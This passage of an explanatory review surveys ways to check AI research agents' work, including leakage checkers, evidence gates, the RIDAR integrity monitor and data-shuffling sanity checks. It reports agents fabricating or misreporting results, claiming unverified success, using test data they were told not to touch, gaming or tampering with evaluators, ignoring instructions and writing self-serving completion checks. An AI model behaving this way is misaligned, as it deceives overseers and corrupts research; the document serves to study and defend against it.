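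Human reviewers also found more errors when they had an AI audit agent's help. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into a paper about an earlier stage of the protein project and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors. The four who also had the checkpoints and an audit agent to question found an average of 3.50. The groups were very small, and the study can't separate the effect of the checkpoints from that of the agent. Of the 33 problems reported by the group with the agent, 14 matched an inserted error, compared with one of 21 in the other group. The unmatched reports may include false alarms and real errors that the researchers hadn't inserted.

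### What checking costs

Machine checking takes much less time than machine research. The 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* took an average of about 14 hours to produce and 28 minutes to judge (1,943 hours and 63 hours in total), so checking added about 3% to the running time. These figures cover only computer time, and a person still has to decide which of the judge's verdicts to believe.

Paying a person to review a paper can easily cost more than having agents produce it. Zhang and colleagues spent about $9 on each of their 117 papers, which would pay a reviewer for about 11 minutes at $50 an hour. The agents also did little checking beforehand, since they spent almost none of their time revising their own work.

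*Beyond fabrication* introduces a program that links each reported number to the experiment it describes by comparing the words around the number with the labels in the result files. Human annotators agreed with 92% of the program's certifications. But it certified only 23% of the results in the test sample, and most of the rest were also correct, so a reviewer can't treat an uncertified number as false.

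The 99 papers that the program checked contained an average of 147 numbers detailed enough to trace. If it certifies 23% of them, a person would have to trace the other 113, which would take nearly four hours, assuming two minutes each. A language model can sort the remainder, but when the researchers tried this with Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported results. The program also didn't finish on 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too big or took too long to process.

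Four hours of tracing would use up a tenth of the time saved if the agent saved a researcher 40 hours, and half if it saved eight. The tracing would show only whether the numbers match the recorded results. Checking whether the test set was clean, or whether the "CD" genes belong together, would require more time and someone who knows the field.

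## Which checks can be written down and enforced?

Tracing an agent's errors after it finishes can take a person hours, so some developers build checks into the work itself. The weakest checks are forms and instructions that somebody has to follow, and the strongest are programs that run even if the agent doesn't call them.

### Checklists and instructions

Kapoor and Narayanan, who collected the published leakage cases, also designed a form called a model info sheet, in which authors argue point by point that their analysis has no leakage. They report that the sheets would have revealed the leak in each of the four civil war papers. An author who has to explain how the team filled gaps in the test data may describe a faulty step without recognising the fault, which gives a referee the chance to spot it.

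*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a broader checklist for research that uses machine learning. It reflects a consensus of 19 researchers from fields including computer science, mathematics, social science and biomedicine. Researchers can use it to plan a study, referees to review one and journals to enforce their standards.

Both forms depend on truthful answers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an info sheet covers only leakage, that authors can make false claims in it, and that others can verify those claims only if they can rerun the analysis. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, argues that the problem is enforcement, since researchers have known how to prevent the most common leaks for over a decade. He points out that checklists such as REFORMS did not keep results affected by leakage out of studies that pool a whole field's findings.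 But this is only weak evidence about how well a checklist works when authors fill it in.

Ding and colleagues have written a checklist for research agents that states the minimum evidence required for each item. The evidence is needed because an agent can fill in a form as fluently as it writes a paper, and many agents write papers that contradict the logs of their own runs.

Instructions to the agent are also a kind of checklist, but agents don't always follow them. Braun, in *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, describes using a coding agent for data science. He couldn't see the short scripts it ran, so he told it to explain each one, in instructions marked IMPORTANT and CRITICAL. By his estimate, it still left out the explanation 80% of the time. He also set up a second agent to challenge the results. It did this well, but he had to watch the first agent or start the second one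 himself. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the scaffold should start the check.

### Checkers that repair the code

Google's MLE-STAR, an agent for machine learning competitions, has such a scaffold. As Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, explain, it handles every solution in the same way before running it:

1. It extracts the part of the code that prepares the data.
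2. A language model looks for leakage in that part.
3. If the model finds a leak, it writes a corrected version.
4. The scaffold puts the correction into the program.

In one example, the agent joined the training and test tables and filled missing ages with the median of the combined data. The checker rewrote the code to use only the training data. Such leaks barely change a score, but the checker matters more when the target gets into the inputs. In a competition about passengers on a fictional spaceship, an agent working without the checker built features from the column it was supposed to predict. Its validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, while its test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%.

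A second checker compares the first solution with the task description and looks for data that the agent hasn't used. In a competition about materials, the agent loaded the main table but ignored the files that describe each material's geometry. Using those files cut the error from 0.0591 to 0.0559, or about 5%. A person would probably have noticed the extra files when they opened the folder.

Each of these figures comes from a single competition. Nam and colleagues' main results don't include the leakage checker's misses and false alarms, or the medal rate without the checker. The checker examines only the code that prepares the data, so it would miss an agent that chooses its final model by test score. It also has no record of when a hospital fills in each column.

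Bao and colleagues gave their checker that record. For each feature, it looks up the source columns and rejects the feature if any of them becomes available too late or if the agent hasn't declared the source. It sends its objections to the agent, which revises its choice. A simpler filter based on column names failed. With the checker's feedback, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o used no leaking columns in ten runs each. With only a plain instruction to predict at admission, they had used leaking columns in nine and four runs, respectively. The newer models that Bao and colleagues tested followed the plain instruction every time, so the checker would have found no leaks in their runs.

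Bao and colleagues regard this result as an upper bound, because the checker's feedback named the columns to remove. In a test with only three runs, a small local model also corrected its choices when the feedback stated the principle without naming a column. It didn't correct them after a bare warning or when it tried again without feedback. Whether or not the feedback names columns, people first have to record when each column becomes available, and a program with that list can delete the late columns without an agent.

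### Rules the agent can't skip

Roth's software builds the rules into the functions that train and score a model. The training function accepts only data that has passed through the splitting function. An engineer or agent can score models on the validation set as often as needed but on the test set only once, and a second attempt stops with an error. Roth expects language models to need this rule, because most of the example code they learned from scores models on the test set. Other tools scan finished code for common leaks with about 93% accuracy, but they only flag the problem.

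Roth lists several gaps in his software. It can't detect changes made to the features before splitting, or a new split in a later session. It also can't recognise a column that contains the answer under another name. An agent free to write any code could bypass it by using a different library. Roth has not yet tested whether people make fewer mistakes with his software.

A stricter rule keeps the protected data out of the agent's reach. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 programs under each set of conditions. In one prompt, the researchers rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any validation or test data it could find. They also gave it the exact location of the validation file. They ran each program twice, once with the data folder in place and once in an isolated environment.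 A scan found no program that rebuilt the data from a public library instead of reading the file. Another model might try that, and hiding a file doesn't block access to copies elsewhere.

Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks that either changed the scoring code or read the test data during training. Both attacks worked when the agent's workspace was open. Each defence alone stopped only one of them, and stopping both required combining the defences. The nanoGPT speedrun's eight-run acceptance rule is also a fixed requirement, but it protects against lucky results rather than attacks.

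### Evidence before a claim

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that reports a task as complete only if there is a record of the work. Before any code runs, an approval gate checks a contract that names the run, the files it must produce and the metrics it must log. The gate rejects vague entries such as "TBD". After the run, a verification gate queries MLflow, a program that records experiments, to check that the run exists and finished, that the files are there and, if the contract requires it, that the metrics are in the permitted range. A task that fails can be corrected up to twice at each stage.

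Chen compared three versions on eight short tasks, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Version | Tasks verified | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to reflect and criticise, no gates | 0 of 8 | The agent claimed success on all eight |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 (Chen gives both figures) | Two failed verification |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | The approval gate blocked one |

The full system took 26 minutes, compared with 24 without gates. The first row exaggerates the problem, because logging was optional in that version and a missing record doesn't prove that the agent did no work. Chen counts the two failures in the second row as false claims, but also reports that the verification gate had blocked both. The approval gate therefore mainly prevented wasted runs. It may also have raised a false alarm, since it blocked a plot-export task that had passed in the version without it.

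Chen ran each task once and argues that this is enough because a record either exists or doesn't. But an agent may create the record in one run and not in another, so eight tasks on an old model are weak evidence of the size of the effect. The gates also don't check the method. Chen's example contract accepts any validation loss between 0 and 5, so a model trained on the test set would pass.

*ScientistOne* (2026) applies the same principle to whole papers by linking claims to evidence as the system makes them. In an audit of 75 papers, none of the rival systems produced papers free of broken links. The faults included invented references, descriptions of methods that didn't exist and scores on the wrong scale. *ScientistOne* does not solve the harder problems of checking whether a cited source supports the claim and whether the conclusions follow.

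### Monitoring the whole run

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) covers far more kinds of mistake by having language models examine everything an agent does. It defines 14 types of research integrity violation.

| Stage | Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Novelty gaming | Presents existing work as original |
| Ideas | Novelty verification evasion | Claims to be first without a proper search |
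| Literature | Citation fabrication | Invents a source or its details |
| Literature | Citation misrepresentation | Cites a real source for something it doesn't support |
| Experiments | Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit limit on data, time or tools |
| Experiments | Result fabrication | Reports a result that no run produced |
| Experiments | Selective reporting | Leaves out unfavourable results |
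| Experiments | Experiment design gaming | Sets up a test that favours its conclusion |
| Experiments | Outcome-dependent design change | Changes the plan after seeing results, to favour the outcome |
| Experiments | Test-case exploitation | Lets test data shape the method |
| Experiments | Evaluator gaming | Exploits how the score is calculated |
| Experiments | Evaluator tampering | Alters the scoring code without saying so |
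| Writing | Scientific reporting manipulation | Describes real work in a way the records contradict |
| Writing | Contribution inflation | Overstates a result or hides a serious limitation |

After a run finishes, one model reads the log in segments. It notes the goals, limits and results, then answers written questions about each suspicious experiment, plan, claim or source, such as whether evaluation data helped shape the method. A second model checks each suspected violation against the log, assigns its type and looks for violations the first one missed. Ordinary software makes sure that the models cover every segment and question and that the passages they cite exist.

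To validate the system, 17 AI researchers labeled the violations in 60 other runs, which averaged about 800 steps. A language model then compared the system's findings with the human labels. About 87% of the findings matched a label, and the system found 83% of the violations the researchers had labeled, though it was less reliable at identifying their type. Without its search for missed violations, the system would have found only 39% of the labeled violations, so a count of violations depends heavily on how long the auditor keeps looking.

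Siow and colleagues then applied the system to 300 runs by six combinations of model and scaffold, with models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The system reported 3,964 violations in 299 of the runs. If its accuracy was the same as on the labeled runs, roughly 500 of these were false alarms, and it missed about 700 real violations. Because nearly every run was flagged, a supervisor would learn almost nothing from a flag alone and more from the details of the reported violations.

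Misdescribed work and overstated results made up 58% of the findings. In one run, an agent classifying plant diseases tested how consistently its method chose the same models across 40 random resamples of the data, a check that experienced practitioners would approve of. One model appeared in 38 resamples, but two others appeared in only 25 and 22. The agent later added a fourth model without repeating the test. It then misreported the result, stating that the chosen core had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples.

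In 88% of the runs on MLE-bench tasks, the agents exploited test data or gamed the evaluator. Siow and colleagues had deliberately left the answers in a folder that the agents could open but were told not to use. The 88% also includes runs in which agents repeatedly tuned on test scores, so it isn't the share that opened the folder.

A live version monitors the run using only the first of the two models and sends the agent feedback. It also keeps the session open until it has reviewed the remaining steps. The 60 reruns ended with an average of 9.4 violations, compared with 14.9 in the original runs. False citations, misused citations and misdescribed work accounted for 60% of the reduction. An agent can often fix these by editing text, without redoing an experiment.

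In eight of the 60 pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the original. Of the 67 violations in these monitored runs, the monitor missed 57 and gave feedback too late on seven, and the agents only partly repaired the other three. So agents usually acted on the feedback they received, unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, whose reviewers had objected to the design of whole projects. The comparison with the original runs may overstate the monitor's benefit, because the final count used the monitor's questions and relied partly on the same model. A second model looked for violations the first had missed, but the count would still omit any that neither model can recognise.

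### Altering the data

An outsider can also test an agent's conclusions without reading its log. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the data and running the agent again. It builds on the Predictability-Computability-Stability framework, under which a trustworthy conclusion should survive reasonable changes to the data and the analysis.

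The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, received a dataset and a yes-or-no question, and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Rewolinski and colleagues tested five changes that should not affect a competent analyst: adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, shuffling the names, telling the agent beforehand that the answer was probably yes, and telling it that the answer was probably no. They ran the agent 20 times with each change, which gave 100 answers per dataset. They collected another 100 after shuffling the values in every column independently, which destroys any real relationship between the columns.

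Two checks use these answers. The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check compares the spread of answers on real and shuffled data. If *f* and *g* are the two distributions, drawn as curves with an area of 1, the overlap is the area they share:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*

The score is 0 if the agent's answers on real data always differ from its answers on noise, and 1 if the two look the same. Rewolinski and colleagues set the limit at 0.2. The table shows four of their 11 datasets.

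| Question | Average, shuffled data | Average, real data | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Passes both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Passes both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Passes only the Yes check |
| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Fails both |

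Of the 11 datasets, five passed both checks, one passed only the Yes check and five failed both. Failing both doesn't mean that the agent made a mistake, since "no" may be the right answer. Relying on one run is risky because the agent answered "yes" at least once on every dataset. On shuffled data, it sometimes did so by misreading statistical significance or by trying several tests and relying on the most favourable.

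When the researchers adjusted the answers so that the true average was exactly 50, the Yes check passed 4.3% of the time, close to its intended false-alarm rate of 5%, though the rate was 12% on one dataset. The Overlap check depends on a limit the user chooses, and the schools question would have passed with a limit of 0.3. Eight of the 11 results settled within ten runs, but the mortgage question needed about 100.

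Asking an agent how sure it is takes much less compute but doesn't work well. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often repeating it would give a higher answer. Its estimates correlated with the true rates at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. People also disagree about such questions. Of 29 human analyses of whether darker-skinned soccer players get more red cards, 76% concluded that they do, compared with 86% of the agent's runs.

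These checks can't detect a conclusion that is stable but wrong. If the X-ray team's table includes the antibiotics column, the agent will find a strong relationship in the real data and none after shuffling, so it will pass both checks. Shuffling every column separately also creates impossible records, such as a pregnant man, so a capable agent might recognise the fake data and be more careful with it. Rewolinski and colleagues list more realistic shuffles as future work.

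### Does a written check become another target?

An agent that learns to satisfy a checker may stop making the mistakes the checker detects but keep making the others. Bao and colleagues report their six checks separately because of this risk, arguing that combining them into one validity score would recreate the incentive that led agents to leak. The risk is greatest when the agent writes the check itself. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a completion check that took its list of experiments from the program the check was supposed to verify.

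A mechanical test on hidden data is much harder to pass without meeting the standard it checks. Suppose a hospital accepts an X-ray model only if it is right about at least 900 of 1,000 images that the agent has never seen. A model with a true accuracy of 87% has about one chance in 470 of passing by luck, and the agent can't improve those odds by writing a more persuasive report. This is probably why Ding and colleagues rank formal proofs and tests that a computer can run near the top of their list of ways to verify research, and a model's opinion near the bottom.

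The protection weakens if the agent can submit repeatedly. If it submits 100 different models, each 87% accurate and with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about one in five. Hidden data also doesn't help when it has the same fault as the visible data, as finished hospital records do. And the test covers only the model, so the agent could still misreport its experiments.

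### Which of the usual checks can software enforce?

To enforce a habit, someone has to write down what counts as a pass and what happens after a failure. *MMLA* (2026), a design for a learning system, requires performance to fall to a range registered in advance when labels are shuffled. If it doesn't, the next step is to investigate leakage, though the rule doesn't specify where to look. The table applies the same approach to the practitioners' checks from earlier.

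| Checks | What people must supply | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Class counts, first loss, one small batch, blank inputs, traced inputs, trivial baseline | The type of task and the metric | Faults that leave the training code working |
| Shuffled labels, new seeds, removed components, equally tuned baseline | A pass mark and enough computing | Leaks and shortcuts that are equally strong in every run |
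| Reproducing a published score | A score they trust | Bugs that the published evaluation shares |
| Duplicates | A rule for what counts as the same image or patient | Copies that the rule doesn't cover |
| When each feature becomes known | A date or stage for every column | Wrong dates |
| Raw examples, data entering the model, errors and correct answers | Labelling rules and a description of normal data | Faults that nobody thought to describe |
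| Loss curves, surprising results | An expected range, written before the run | Faults that keep the result within the range |

Software can already run the checks in the first two rows, most of which need little or no knowledge of the subject. The checks in the next three rows need a person to supply a fact or a rule, usually only once for each dataset. A hospital that records when staff fill in each column can reuse that record for every model it builds.

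The checks in the last two rows are harder to write down and enforce. A model can compare images with a written description, but somebody has to know that a clinic's software might enter "50" for a missing age. For surprising results, the X-ray team could write down that it expects 85% to 92% and have the scaffold stop at anything higher. That would catch a score of 99% but miss leaks like those in the hospital models, whose scores looked believable. On a new problem, the team may have no basis for choosing a range.

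Writing down an expectation may not change what the agent does. Braun knew that his dataset was among the most carefully maintained in the company, so missing values probably meant that he or the agent had misunderstood it. He told the agent this repeatedly, but it kept blaming a "data issue". In other cases, he learned what to write only after something went wrong. The agent treated a 1% error rate as a good result for a class that turned out to have five examples. It also added a time limit that cut off nine of 20 simulations, and didn't mention this in its summary. Now that these problems have been identified, a scaffold could easily enforce a minimum sample size and require a count of failed runs.

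Other teams may have to work out the same checks and repairs for themselves. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a shared collection of checks and repairs as an open problem for data agents. Repairs are also hard to reuse, according to the paper, because they are usually tied to one dataset's columns and layout.
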